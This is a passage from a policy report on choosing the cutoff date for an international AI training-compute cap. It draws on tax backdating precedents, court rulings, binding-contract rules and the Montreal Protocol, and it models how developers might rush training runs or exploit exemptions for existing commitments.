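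Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers by starting from investment in the largest run instead of total compute. It projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Under that projection, a three-year gap starting in January 2027 would exempt at least 170 additional models.

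The early counts fit Kumar and Manning's forecast but hardly test it, since Epoch AI had already counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP when they published it in April 2025. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33, and the halfway point between the forecast's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. Two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, against a halfway point of three or four. In Kumar and Manning's own check, the forecast's ranges included every observed value from 2020 to 2023, but this is also weak evidence because they had fitted their forecasting model to data from those years.

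Epoch's list stops in mid-2025 and leaves out 22 models that might also have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of closed models have disclosed little since, so the figures of 77 and 24 for the end of 2026 are still forecasts. The trend towards smaller main training runs with more post-training could have kept the second figure down. Negotiators would need a proper register of models to know how many a given cutoff exempts.

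### What the theory of legal transitions says about exemptions

Lawyers and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether people who invested under an old rule deserve protection from a new one. The traditional answer was yes, because they had relied on the law. Graetz's *Legal Transitions* (1977) challenged this answer for income tax. Shaviro's *When disadvantageous changes in tax rules are introduced, taxpayers should not receive transition relief* summarises the critique that it is circular to assume a law will never change, and that laws change often. An exemption can also produce a windfall. If a government repeals a housing tax break for new homes only, builders build fewer homes, and existing homes, which keep the break, rise in value. An exempt AI model would gain value in the same way if a cap stopped rivals from training its equal.

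Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and lawyer, extended the argument to legal change in general in 1986. His *Transition Policy* (2003) restates it with an analogy to floods. The risk of flooding leads people to build less on a flood plain, as it should. If they expect the government to compensate them, they ignore part of the risk and build too much. Similarly, the prospect of a ban discourages a company from investing heavily in a product that may turn out to be harmful, unless the company expects an exemption for whatever it has already built.

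Expecting an exemption also weakens a developer's incentive to prepare for a cap. Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on getting more out of small models, which would save it $1 billion if a cap came and its large model was not exempt. If the chance of a cap is 50%, the preparation is worth $500 million to a developer with no chance of exemption. It is worth only $50 million to a developer that is 90% sure of exemption, so that developer will not spend the $200 million. A late cutoff therefore leaves the industry less ready for the cap when it arrives and more inclined to lobby against it.

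Exemptions protect investors from risk, but Kaplow argues that large companies with many shareholders can bear risk without the government's help. Most leading AI developers fit that description. Kaplow would even apply a rule to the past if a product was harmful all along and the government has only just found out, because companies should have expected to pay for the earlier harm too. A ban from that point on is enough if the harm arises only because circumstances have changed. The case for a compute cap fits this second situation better, since much of it is about what future models could do.

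Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, defends some exemptions. When a better smoke scrubber comes on the market, a new factory should install it, but a factory that already has a scrubber meeting the old standard should switch only if the additional reduction in harm exceeds the cost of switching. In one of Shavell's examples, the new device costs $20,000 and would reduce expected harm by a further $14,000, so the owner should keep the old one. If the owner could sell the old device for $10,000, the net cost would fall to $10,000 and switching would be worthwhile. Shavell argues that the case against exemptions holds where companies pay for all the harm they cause, as with a pollution tax, but is misleading where the law sets a fixed standard. A compute cap is a fixed standard, so this defense of exemptions applies to it.

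Shavell's argument supports a late cutoff less than it may seem to. A factory's old scrubber already reduces pollution, but a large model trained before any cap contains no comparable precaution. If a company has taken no precaution, Shavell's case for exempting it rests on the cost of changing over, which for a widely used model includes the loss of its services. That cost is small for a model still in training, and the developer can use the chips for other work, much as the factory can sell its scrubber. In Shavell's basic model, companies also obey the current rule, and none builds a factory early to win an exemption. Shavell's reasoning therefore fits models already in use before the announcement, and Kaplow's fits models started afterwards. Together, they favour a cutoff near the announcement.

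### Would an earlier cutoff only move the rush earlier?

Few governments can announce a cap without warning. Kaplow notes that legal change is never instantaneous, because the chance of it rises before the reform happens. Developers could respond to the first rumours of an announcement cutoff just as they would to the announcement of a late cutoff.

Their odds would be much worse. Suppose that once rumours begin, the announcement has a one-in-six chance of coming each month, and that a training run takes six months. The chance of finishing before the announcement is (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. If the chance that a cap will ever bind is still only 10%, q × e is about 3%, compared with 45% in the earlier example of a late cutoff. The same $2.8 billion of extra training would then pay only if V exceeded about $84 billion, instead of $6.2 billion.

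A scheduled announcement is easier to beat. If developers expected the G20 summit of November 2027 to produce a cap with the summit date as its cutoff, they could plan runs to end in October. Their chance of exemption would be high, and only q would deter them. An early cutoff would also raise V for developers who beat it, because exempt models would be scarcer. If starting a run is enough to qualify, a developer can also start several at the first rumour for very little money and decide later which to finish.

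Moving the rush to before the announcement would reduce the problem but not solve it. Even a successful rush would exempt much smaller models, because training runs would be smaller at that earlier date. A developer that tripled its 10²⁷ FLOP run in time for the announcement would have an exempt model of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under an entry-into-force cutoff 24 months later, its ordinary model would be eight times that size even without a rush.

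This depends on developers believing that the announced cutoff will survive the negotiation. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the final treaty will move it to entry into force. With a 50% chance of a cap and a 90% chance of finishing in time, q × e is about 14%, and the larger run pays off if V exceeds $21 billion. The EU's late postponement of its high-risk cutoff gives developers a reason to take the possibility of a later cutoff seriously.

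## How do tax laws take effect from the day they are announced?

If a finance minister promises in March to end a tax break when a law passes in July, people who can use the break will hurry to do so first. Ministers therefore often announce a change together with the date from which it will apply, usually that same day. The legislature passes the law months later, and it covers transactions made since the announcement. To prevent the rush, ministers need people to believe in the cutoff before the law exists.

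Suppose a minister announces on 1 March that profits from any sale of a certain bond from that day on will be taxable, and the law passes on 15 July. An investor who sold on 20 February owes nothing. An investor who sold on 10 April owed nothing at the time but owes tax once the law passes. The second investor had known about the plan for almost six weeks and could have kept the bond. If the bill had failed, neither investor would owe anything.

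The April seller is in much the same position as the company that starts training the hypothetical model Egret a month after governments announce a cap. Both act lawfully, knowing that a later law may take away the benefit.

### Britain's Budget resolutions

In Britain only an Act of Parliament can impose a tax, but governments used to collect income tax from Budget day based only on a House of Commons resolution. Thomas Gibson Bowles, a former MP, sued the Bank of England for deducting tax in this way and won in 1912. Parliament passed a law the next year that gave such resolutions temporary legal force.

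Under its successor, the *Provisional Collection of Taxes Act 1968*, MPs can vote on Budget day to make changes to existing taxes take effect provisionally. They must confirm each change within ten sitting days. A bill containing it must then pass its second reading, the first vote on a bill's principle, within thirty sitting days. The provisional effect lasts at most seven months. If the bill fails or the time runs out, the tax authority must repay what it has collected.

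This procedure covers changes to existing taxes but not completely new ones. For a new customs duty, officials can instead require an importer to give security, which guarantees payment if the law passes. The importer can keep trading while the law is pending but cannot use the delay to avoid the duty.

### The Rees conditions

Ministers can also announce a date without any resolution and later ask Parliament to backdate the law to it. The old law stays in force in the meantime. On 26 March 1974, the Chancellor announced capital transfer tax, a British tax on gifts and inheritances, and said that it would apply to gifts made after that day. There was a general election before the bill appeared in December. Parliament passed the Act in March 1975 and kept the original date. Geoffrey Howe, the Conservative Treasury spokesman, later pointed out that no MP had voted against the bill at second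 reading.

Howe was speaking in a parliamentary debate on 12 July 1978 about a tax avoidance scheme (Hansard, 1978). A wealthy taxpayer joined a partnership that placed two opposite bets on commodity prices, so that a loss on one would come with a gain on the other. The partnership closed the losing bet first. The taxpayer set that loss against other income and, as agreed in advance, left the partnership before the gain arrived.

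Joel Barnett, a Treasury minister, warned on 25 November 1977 that the next Finance Bill, the annual tax bill, would stop the scheme. But the bill applied from 6 April 1976, more than a year and a half before the warning. In his Budget speech on 11 April 1978 (Hansard, 1978), Denis Healey, the Chancellor, defended the backdating by saying that promoters sold a new scheme as soon as officials detected the old one.

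Peter Rees, a Conservative MP and tax barrister, had replied in committee with four conditions for backdating a tax law:

1. The government must have given taxpayers a precise warning.
2. It must refer the problem immediately to a committee of tax officials and professional advisers.
3. If the committee can devise a suitable rule, the government must publish the draft clauses at once.
4. The measure must go into the next Finance Bill without fail.

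Howe applied these conditions to two schemes and reached a different start date for each. For the commodity scheme, Howe accepted 25 November 1977. The other scheme used sales with a right to repurchase. The government had announced action against it on 2 December 1976 but left that action out of the 1977 Finance Bill. Howe argued that the announcement therefore no longer counted and that the rule should start only in April 1978.

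Barnett agreed with all four conditions but thought they would not stop the industry. Promoters could sell a scheme until the day of the warning, keep the tax savings from those sales, and then launch the next one. Barnett put the tax at stake in three known schemes at nearly £200 million. John Pardoe, a Liberal MP, called that figure "poppycock" and opposed any backdating against the taxpayer's interests. He did not think a minister's written answer could stand in for legislation. In the Lords a week later, a peer complained that the bill broke with the accepted practice of backdating a law only to the day and hour of the announcement (Hansard, 1978). Parliament still passed the bill with the 1976 date.

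Barnett's objection also matters for a compute cap. A developer might get around the definition of a training run, for example by training several models below the cap and merging them. Governments could announce a correction, but if it applied only from the day it was announced, every model made this way before then would be exempt.

An imprecise warning also leaves the cutoff date open to dispute. In 1955 ministers warned several times that they might act against "dividend stripping", in which a buyer takes a company's profits out as a dividend and then claims a tax loss on its shares. Three years later, MPs were arguing over which warning counted (Hansard 1958). In the Budget speech, the Chancellor had proposed 26 October 1955, the date of the first warning, but an amendment proposed 13 December, the date of the last. A developer who hears a series of speeches about a possible AI cap would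 face the same uncertainty.

### The 2011 protocol

HM Treasury's *Tackling tax avoidance* (2011) sets out the British government's protocol for tax changes that ministers announce outside the Budget and that apply before Parliament has passed the law. Ministers should normally make such an announcement only if there is a significant risk to public revenue, significant new information has revealed the risk or its scale, and an immediate change is expected to prevent significant losses. A new reading of the law by the tax authority counts as new information only if a court ruling prompted it.

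The minister must announce that the change will apply from a date before the law passes, and give enough technical detail to warn people clearly. Draft clauses should follow as soon as practicable, and the measure must go into the next available Finance Bill. The government then consults on whether the draft would work, but not on whether to make the change or when. Applying a change from a date before its announcement should be "wholly exceptional".

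Gauke, a Treasury minister, made an announcement under the draft protocol on 9 March 2011, two weeks before the final version appeared (Gauke 2011). The announcement immediately stopped a scheme in which companies claimed tax relief twice for the same leased machinery.

The protocol also deals with the risk that consultation prompts people to act before a new rule applies. Ministers may consult a few people in confidence beforehand, but only if this would not lead others to act early. HM Treasury adds that a rule may occasionally have to apply from the day the government publishes draft clauses for comment. The exemption then closes on the day public debate starts.

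Some warnings have been vague despite the protocol. RPC's *Retrospective legislation*, a law firm's review, quotes a minister's threat to act "swiftly, without notice and retrospectively" if people found inappropriate ways around new rules. Taxpayers could not tell from such a threat exactly which transactions a later law would cover, so it would fail Rees's first condition.

A precise date may still need long supporting rules. When Britain cut the lifetime limit on a tax relief for people selling businesses from £10 million to £1 million, the change took five lines of draft legislation, according to the law firm Collyer Bristow. Another two and a half pages covered deals made before the Budget to keep the old limit. Many people had expected the cut, so a Budget-day cutoff alone would have missed these deals. A compute treaty that exempted any training run already under way would need similar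 rules against token runs started only to qualify.

### Australia's six-month rule

Australian governments also announced tax changes by press release, and some of the bills followed only years later. Taxpayers had to plan around a law that did not yet exist, without seeing its wording. In November 1988 opposition senators moved to limit this practice. According to the Australian Senate (1988), Senator Hill's amendments gave notice of a time limit on backdating tax bills to the date of a press release.

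The resolution gives the government six calendar months from the announcement to introduce a bill or publish a draft. If it misses the deadline, the Senate will amend the bill so that it applies no earlier than the day the government introduced it or published the draft. The Senate can still decide otherwise in a particular case. If the government announced a change on 1 January and published nothing until 1 September, the rule would start on 1 September, and transactions in the eight months before would not be covered.

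A government can meet the deadline and keep its announcement date by publishing a draft within six months, even if Parliament takes two years to pass the law. The resolution also does not force the government to produce a bill at all. When a new government took office in 2013, it found more than 90 announced tax and pension measures that Parliament had never enacted, some dating back to 2001. It soon decided to drop more than half.

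This record shows that taxpayers who ignore an announcement sometimes turn out to be right. In 2014 Parliament had to pass a law to protect people who had filed their taxes assuming the abandoned measures would go through. The record does not show that announced cutoffs are usually abandoned, because many of the measures were tax concessions or technical corrections, and a new government is more likely to drop so many measures at once.

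The Australian Taxation Office now publishes guidance, *Administrative treatment of retrospective legislation*, on what happens to taxpayers who follow the existing law and to those who anticipate the announced change. A taxpayer who guesses wrong can usually correct the return later. A backlog of proposals remains. For example, *November legislative flurry* (2024), a review of new legislation by the law firm HSF Kramer, mentions tax proposals for which the government had not introduced a bill.

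Opponents of a backdated bill also get a second chance to object to its start date. *Discouraging retrospective legislative changes* (The Tax Institute, 2012) reports that objections from the institute, a professional body, led the House of Representatives to send one such bill to a committee, even though the government had announced the changes beforehand. In a case of much longer backdating, the government's draft rules on foreign investors' capital gains would have applied from 12 December 2006, but it dropped that date from the bill it introduced on 2 July 2026 (The Tax Institute, 2026).

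### How courts have judged these dates

The German Constitutional Court's decision of 3 December 1997 concerned a tax break for merchant ships, which, like large AI models, take a long time to build. The tax break let investors write off part of a ship's cost unusually fast. On 25 April 1996 the government announced that it would end the tax break, and the law that followed in December limited it to ships contracted before that April date. An investor in a ship with a later contract complained that the tax break had still been law when the parties signed.

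The court upheld the date, with one judge dissenting. It accepted that the law changed the consequences of a decision the investor had already made, which the German constitution normally forbids. People may ordinarily rely on existing law until parliament's final vote to change it, so a government announcement does not by itself remove their protection. But the court found a compelling public reason for an exception. If the benefit had lasted until the law passed, investors could have defeated the purpose of ending it by rushing to sign contracts. Governments would make the same argument for an announcement cutoff on AI training.

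The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result in "Goed Wonen" (case C-376/02, 2005). Goed Wonen, a Dutch housing foundation, had built homes and paid value added tax (VAT) on the construction. A landlord that only lets homes cannot reclaim this tax. Goed Wonen instead gave a related foundation a ten-year right to use the homes, which counted as a taxable sale and allowed a refund. On 31 March 1995 the Dutch government announced a bill against such arrangements, which would apply from six o'clock that evening. Goed Wonen made its deal four weeks later, and the law passed on 29 December.

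The court held that EU law normally rules out backdating a law but allows it exceptionally, to stop people from using an arrangement on a large scale while parliament is working on the law against it. This is allowed only if the government had warned them of both the new law and its earlier starting date, clearly enough for them to understand what it would mean for their transactions. The court left the Dutch courts to decide whether the announcement had been clear enough.

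In United States v. Carlton (1994), the US Supreme Court went further and allowed a tax change to apply from a date before any warning had been given. A 1986 law gave estates a tax deduction for selling shares to an employee share-ownership plan, but Congress forgot to require that the dead person had owned the shares. In December 1986 Jerry Carlton, the executor of an estate, bought 1.5 million shares in the telephone company MCI and sold them two days later to MCI's employee plan at a loss of about $600,000. The deduction cut the estate's tax by $2.5 million. The tax authority announced in January 1987 that it would not allow such deductions, and in December Congress amended the law as though the ownership requirement had been there from the start.

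All nine justices ruled against Carlton. The majority opinion required only that the backdating serve a legitimate purpose by rational means. The change met this test because Congress was correcting a mistake that could have cost up to $7 billion instead of the expected $300 million, acted promptly, and reached back little more than a year. Carlton had relied on the law as written, but the majority said this did not protect him because a tax law is not a promise. Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but warned that reaching back much further would raise serious constitutional questions.

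In Untermyer v. Anderson (1928), the Supreme Court struck down the first federal gift tax as applied to a gift made in May 1924, days before the bill became law. In Carlton, the court distinguished that case partly because the gift tax was wholly new, whereas Congress in 1987 was amending an existing tax. A compute cap would also be wholly new, so Carlton gives it less support than the result alone suggests.

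The European Court of Human Rights has considered what people could foresee when judging retroactive tax law. *Retrospective legislation* (Glaser, 2008) describes a case in which British building societies sought to recover tax because the regulations behind it were defective. Parliament validated the regulations retroactively, and the court accepted this because the societies had known that Parliament would probably try to block their claims. A developer that rushed a training run to beat an announced cap would have a similarly weak case for claiming surprise.

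Glaser also points to a limit set in Gemeente Leusden (2004), where the EU Court of Justice held that a government may withdraw a tax advantage but must respect taxpayers' legitimate expectations in how it does so. Glaser finds it easier to justify changing the consequences of an unfinished transaction than those of a completed one, provided that people who cannot back out without serious loss get some protection. Governments often protect them by exempting contracts signed before the cutoff.

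### A date shared by many countries

All these dates came from one government and one legislature. The closest precedent for a treaty cutoff is the global minimum tax, under which large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. More than 135 governments agreed on its outline in October 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosted the talks and published model rules on 20 December 2021, which each country was to write into its own law.

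Governments expected companies to rearrange their affairs before the first national laws took effect. A company could have one subsidiary sell a patent to another at a high price, in a country that did not tax the gain. The buyer could then deduct that price from its profits over many years, reducing what it owed under the minimum tax. If the patent was recorded at $10 million in the seller's accounts and the buyer paid $500 million, the additional $490 million of deductions could save up to $73.5 million at a 15% rate.

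The model rules remove this advantage for most assets that companies transfer within a group after 30 November 2021 and before the minimum tax starts to apply to them. The buyer generally has to keep using the seller's old figure, $10 million in the example. This changes only how later tax bills are calculated. The transfer remains lawful, and no one has to pay minimum tax for 2021.

The date fell 20 days before the rules were published, so a company that moved a patent in early December 2021 could not yet read the exact text. Britain passed its law in July 2023, while HSF Kramer reports that Australia's parliament did not pass its three Acts until November 2024. Both countries could still use the common date because it was part of the model rules and did not depend on when each legislature voted.

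The minimum tax also let other countries collect the difference if one country taxed a company's profits too lightly, so refusing to join did not necessarily protect local companies. This threat was weaker against a country as powerful as the United States, which did not adopt the rules. In January 2026, the participating governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the two main cross-border charges. A shared date can therefore last for years, but it is not enough to keep the most important country in the system.

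### What an AI treaty would lack

The table shows how long people had to wait between the announcement and the law. For the minimum tax, it counts from the cutoff.

| Rule | Announcement or cutoff | Law passed | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| British capital transfer tax | March 1974 | March 1975 | 12 |
| British commodity scheme | November 1977 | July 1978 | 8 |
| Dutch property VAT | March 1995 | December 1995 | 9 |
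| German ship investments | April 1996 | December 1996 | 8 |
| US share-sale deduction | January 1987 | December 1987 | 11 |
| Global minimum tax, Britain | November 2021 | July 2023 | 19 |
| Global minimum tax, Australia | November 2021 | November 2024 | 36 |

The national laws all followed their announcements within about a year. A compute treaty could take much longer, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. The courts that accepted backdating judged gaps of a year or less, so we can infer little from their decisions about a cutoff that stays provisional for four years. The minimum tax shows that a longer wait is possible, but the companies it affected could keep trading throughout and lost only a future deduction.

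Governments could meet the requirement for a precise text much more easily, because a cap is a number they could publish on the day of the announcement, along with the qualifying event and the method for counting compute. They would also satisfy the Australian six-month rule if they published a full draft treaty within six months, however long ratification took. A G20 declaration supporting limits on dangerous AI would not be enough, because a developer could not tell from it whether a particular training run would count.

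A compute treaty would be less likely to pass than a British tax change. British taxpayers take a Budget announcement seriously because the government usually has a majority in the Commons, and the Commons can give the change provisional force that day. No government controls the legislatures of all the countries that would have to ratify a compute treaty. Developers could reasonably doubt that the announced date would ever bind them, given the American president's hostility to AI regulation and the Senate's power to block a treaty.

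The tax system can also reverse the effects of an announcement if the bill fails. The authority repays the money, and taxpayers who followed the abandoned rule can often amend their returns. But a developer that cancels a training run cannot recover the lost time, and its rivals may have kept training in the meantime. The most cautious companies would therefore lose the most if a treaty failed, which gives every developer a reason to keep training until the outcome is clear.

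Treaty negotiators could not easily use surprise either. A finance minister can prepare a change with a few officials and announce it the same afternoon. An international cap would require talks among several governments, some of which would consult their own AI companies, so the plan would be hard to keep secret.

Some of these gaps would be smaller if countries followed the example of the minimum tax and agreed on a common date for separate national laws. A country whose government has a disciplined majority could then pass its law within months, without waiting for the slowest country to ratify. Governments can collect tax that another country fails to charge, but they can't do the same with excess FLOP. They could instead bar companies from selling or running a model above the cap within their borders if the developer trained it after the common date, wherever the training took place.

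## How do binding-contract rules treat projects already under way?

An early cutoff can hurt people who committed themselves before they had any warning. Suppose a bakery orders a custom-made oven in February, and in March the government announces that equipment delivered from then on will no longer earn a tax credit. The bakery was not trying to beat the rule, and it can't cancel without paying the manufacturer. Lawmakers often exempt such buyers through a binding-contract rule, as Germany did for merchant ships already under contract.

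Exempting projects already under binding contract answers the most sympathetic complaint against an early cutoff and helps a backdated law survive in court. But the old rule then still applies to things nobody has built yet, for as long as the contracts last. Anyone with a vague enough contract can also decide after the announcement what to build under it, so the strictness of an early cutoff depends on how the law defines a commitment.

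### The American tax definition

The US Congress has used the phrase "written binding contract" in tax laws for decades, so officials have had to define it in some detail. Two parts of the 2017 tax law depend on it.

The first concerns executive pay. A public company can deduct no more than $1 million a year of each top executive's pay from its taxable profits. Before 2018, commissions and performance-based pay did not count towards that limit. Congress ended this exclusion but kept it for pay under a written binding contract in effect on 2 November 2017. That was the day of the proposal, according to Davis Polk's *IRS Issues Guidance Clarifying Tax Reform Changes to Section 162(m)* (2018), and the president signed the law seven weeks later.

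The second concerns depreciation, the gradual deduction of what a business pays for equipment. The 2017 law let businesses deduct the full cost in the first year, instead of half, if they acquired the equipment after 27 September 2017. Equipment bought under an earlier binding contract did not qualify, so a company gains if its old contract was not binding, the opposite of the rule for executive pay. Congress used the same approach in July 2025, with a cutoff of 19 January 2025. The IRS (2026), the US tax authority, told taxpayers to apply the 2017 test with the new dates.

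The IRS defined a binding contract in its 2019 depreciation rules. A contract is binding only if the buyer's obligations are enforceable under state law. If it limits damages to a specified amount, that amount must be at least 5% of the total price. A buyer who can cancel for a full refund is not bound. However, a contract can be binding even if breaking it would cost the buyer little. For example, if a buyer irrevocably agrees to pay $100 for something worth $99, the contract is binding even though the seller could recover only $1 in damages.

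A contract can still be binding if it depends on a condition that neither party controls, such as a regulator's approval. If one party controls the condition, the purchase dates from the day the condition is met. If either party can cancel without penalty for a time, the purchase dates from the end of that period.

Options and letters of intent do not count as binding contracts. A supply agreement counts only once it fixes both the amount and the design. In one IRS example, a company agreed on 1 September 2017 to buy 20 lamps without choosing a model, and ordered a particular model on 1 December. The purchase dates from December, but would have dated from September if the first agreement had named the model. A contract for a component, such as an aircraft engine, does not count as a contract for the whole product.

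When a company builds something for itself, there is no seller, so the IRS dates the project from when "physical work of a significant nature" began. Planning, design, research and raising money do not count. The company can instead choose the date on which its spending first passed 10% of the total cost. In one example, a company started building a petrol station on 1 September 2017, stopped work for six months in November 2018 and then finished it. The whole $4.6 million cost kept the original start date. A compute treaty with the same rule would let a developer start a training run just before the cutoff, leave it idle and resume it when convenient.

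### When the parties change the contract

People can also keep an old contract but change its terms. The 2017 law exempts a contract only if the parties have not modified it "in any material respect" on or after the cutoff, according to Tax Notes' *Exec Comp Guidance Addresses Covered Employees, Grandfather Rule*. Under a proposed rule that Tax Notes quotes, the exemption also covers only what the company was legally obliged to pay on that date. If a contract promised a $3 million bonus but let the company cut it to $1 million at will, usually only $1 million would be exempt.

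The IRS's *Bulletin No. 2021–3* (2021) gives the example of an executive who signed a three-year contract on 2 October 2017 for $2 million a year. The pay is exempt until the end of 2020. The contract then renews automatically unless the company ends it, but the IRS treats the renewal as a new contract because the company could have ended it. A raise to $2.05 million does not end the exemption because it is no more than a reasonable cost-of-living increase. A much larger raise would create a new contract from the date of the raise, though pay already received would stay exempt. Putting the raise in a separate agreement does not avoid this if the extra pay is for substantially the same work.

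The exemption can also cover only part of a payment. In a variation on the example, the company dismisses the executive in 2019 and owes severance of twice the salary plus twice any recent bonuses, or $5.4 million. The exemption covers $4.2 million of this. The other $1.2 million is not exempt because it comes from a bonus that the company chose to pay in 2018, after the cutoff.

An AI model is harder to divide in this way. If a developer had an exemption for a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and doubled the run halfway through, nobody could separate the exempt weights from the rest afterwards. But developers save copies of a model during training, so a treaty could exempt the last copy saved before the change.

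### When has construction begun?

American air pollution law combines an announcement cutoff with an exemption for projects already under way. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, a plant is new, and must meet the stricter standard, if its construction or modification commenced after the government proposed or published the standard, whichever came first. A company that starts building between the proposal and the final rule must comply with a standard whose wording may still change.

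Under Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, an owner has commenced a project after starting a continuous programme of construction or signing a contract to carry one out within a reasonable time. The Potomac Electric Power Company argued that it had commenced Unit 4 of its Chalk Point power station in Maryland before 17 August 1971, when the EPA proposed its standard for such plants, but the EPA disagreed. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Potomac Electric Power Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), a federal appeals court upheld the agency's view that construction commences once the owner has a sufficiently binding contract to build the facility. Justia's text of the ruling shows that the EPA's decision concerned the unit's boiler rather than the whole power station.

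Plant operators have an incentive to stay outside the stricter standards, as the court noted in Asarco v. EPA, reported in Environmental Law Reporter (1978). The court struck down an EPA rule that let operators make changes that increased a unit's pollution, without meeting the new standard, if they cut pollution elsewhere in the same plant. An AI developer could try something similar by describing a large new training run as an update to an exempt model.

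The exemption for old plants had no end date. Many coal plants that were exempt from the 1971 standard ran for decades, partly because a replacement would have had to meet the standard.

### Factories in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, applied a similar exemption to countries. It limited each country's production to a percentage of its 1986 level. This was a problem for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 included factories that were not yet running.

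Article 2(6) let a developed country add the output of such factories to its 1986 figure on these conditions:

- The factory was under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature.
- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The country completed it by 31 December 1990.
- Its output did not raise the country's yearly consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

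The treaty also required the country to notify its secretariat of the addition.

Formal negotiations had begun only in December 1986, so the legislation date prevented a government from responding to them by approving a new factory in the spring of 1987 and signing the building contract that summer. The contract date alone would have allowed this. Both dates also came before the treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989. When governments extended the treaty to more chemicals in 1990, they extended this clause too and left both dates unchanged.

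The later cuts still applied to these factories. Suppose a country made 100,000 tonnes in 1986 and had a 10,000-tonne factory under way. Its baseline would rise to 110,000 tonnes, and a 50% cut would then limit its production to 55,000 tonnes. For a country of 280 million people, roughly the population of the Soviet Union, the consumption limit was 140,000 tonnes a year, weighted by how much damage each chemical does.

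An exempt AI model would be harder to limit afterwards than an exempt factory. A factory has to keep producing to do harm, so governments can reduce its output year by year, but a finished model can be copied at almost no cost. AI developers also rarely have anything like a five-year plan in national legislation. A treaty could require another public record that predates the negotiations, such as a notice of a planned training run filed with a regulator, but few countries require such notices.

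### Wind and solar farms in 2025 and 2026

The United States recently tightened its definition of a started project because it expected developers to exploit the old one. A law enacted on 4 July 2025 ended two tax credits for wind and solar farms that begin operating after 2027. Farms were exempt from that deadline if construction began by 4 July 2026, so developers had a year to start.

Until then, according to The Tax Adviser, a developer could show that construction had begun either by starting significant physical work or by spending at least 5% of the project's cost and then continuing to make progress. For a $200 million solar farm, buying $10 million of equipment would meet the 5% threshold, even if the equipment was still in a warehouse. Three days after the law passed, President Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent the "artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility". The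 IRS's *Beginning of Construction Requirements for Purposes of the Termination of Clean Electricity* (2025) then removed the spending test for all wind farms and for solar projects above 1.5 megawatts.

The IRS published this notice, which was meant to discourage developers from rushing to qualify, on 15 August 2025, but it applied only to projects not yet begun by 2 September. Mondaq's *New Beginning of Construction Guidelines Issued for Wind and Solar Tax Credits* pointed out that developers who could raise the money quickly might still qualify under the old test during those 18 days.

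The remaining test has weaknesses too. Digging a foundation or installing racks for solar panels counts as physical work, while clearing the site or getting permits does not. But the IRS sets no minimum amount of work and treats several facilities in one project as a single facility, so a few turbine foundations could qualify a large wind farm. The developer must then keep building, but the IRS requires no further proof of this if the project begins operating within four calendar years after the year construction began, which means by the end of 2030 for a wind farm started in June 2026.

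There is no public count of the projects that started before the July 2026 deadline. The notice doesn't require developers to register a start, and many won't have to prove one until they claim the credit, perhaps in 2031. The episode is good evidence that officials feared token starts, but we don't yet know how many developers made them.

### A developer with three commitments

Suppose governments announce a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 March 2027, with that day as the cutoff and an exemption for existing commitments. An invented company, Saltmarsh, has made three:

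- In January it signed a five-year contract to rent 100,000 H100-class chips from a cloud company. At $2 an hour for each chip, it will pay about $8.8 billion whether or not it uses them.
- On 1 February it agreed to buy up to 50,000 chips, and either side can cancel free of charge for 60 days.
- It has half built a data centre, which has walls and foundations but no chips.

The cloud contract is the most dangerous for the treaty. Saltmarsh is certainly bound to pay, so an exemption for "training under contracts in force on the cutoff date" would cover everything it trains on those chips until 2032. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each, the chips could perform 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, enough for 158 models the size of Egret, the earlier example (4 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Saltmarsh could also spend about ten months training one model of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the cap. The exemption would apply even if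 Saltmarsh had planned none of these models when it signed. The contract is not unusually large, since Anthropic's agreement to rent Colossus 1 covers about three times as much computing power.

The American tax definition would close most of this loophole. Computing power is only a component of a model, and a contract for 100,000 chips does not identify a model, just as the first lamp agreement did not identify a lamp. The chip purchase also fails because "up to 50,000" does not fix an amount and because the free cancellation period lasts until 2 April, a month after the cutoff.

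Saltmarsh has begun building its data centre, but the cap restricts training, and a data centre can also serve users. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, a proposal of May 2026, would make a comparable distinction by letting a company build the non-polluting parts of a plant before it has an air permit. By the same logic, pouring concrete for a data centre would not count as starting a training run.

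The contract has to identify the planned run, or the exemption would also cover almost every later one. Suppose Saltmarsh had also signed a contract on 10 February for 28 million chip-hours to train Egret, starting by 1 April. The contract limits the run to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and describes a model with about 670 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion word fragments. Inspectors could check each of these figures. Without the description, Saltmarsh could call any model Egret. Without the limit, it could enlarge the run, and without the start date, it could delay the run for years and still claim the exemption.

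| Commitment | If any binding compute contract is enough | If the contract must identify the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract | Exempts up to 158 models of Egret's size | Exempts nothing |
| Chip purchase | Exempts nothing, because of the cancellation period | Exempts nothing |
| Half-built data centre | Exempts nothing, unless construction also counts | Exempts nothing |
| Contract for the Egret run | Exempts Egret | Exempts Egret, up to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and if it starts by 1 April |

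Even a detailed contract can give a developer a cheap option to train a model. At $2 a chip-hour, the Egret run costs about $56 million. If the treaty copied the 5% minimum for damages, Saltmarsh could sign the contract and later cancel it for $2.8 million. It could reserve a hundred different runs of that size for $280 million and decide later which to carry out. A 5% spending test would be just as cheap to pass. The American percentages suit purchases in which the buyer mainly wants the goods. Under a cap, the exemption itself could be worth billions, so the damages would have to be much higher to show that a developer meant to train the model.

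### Backdated contracts and contracts between affiliates

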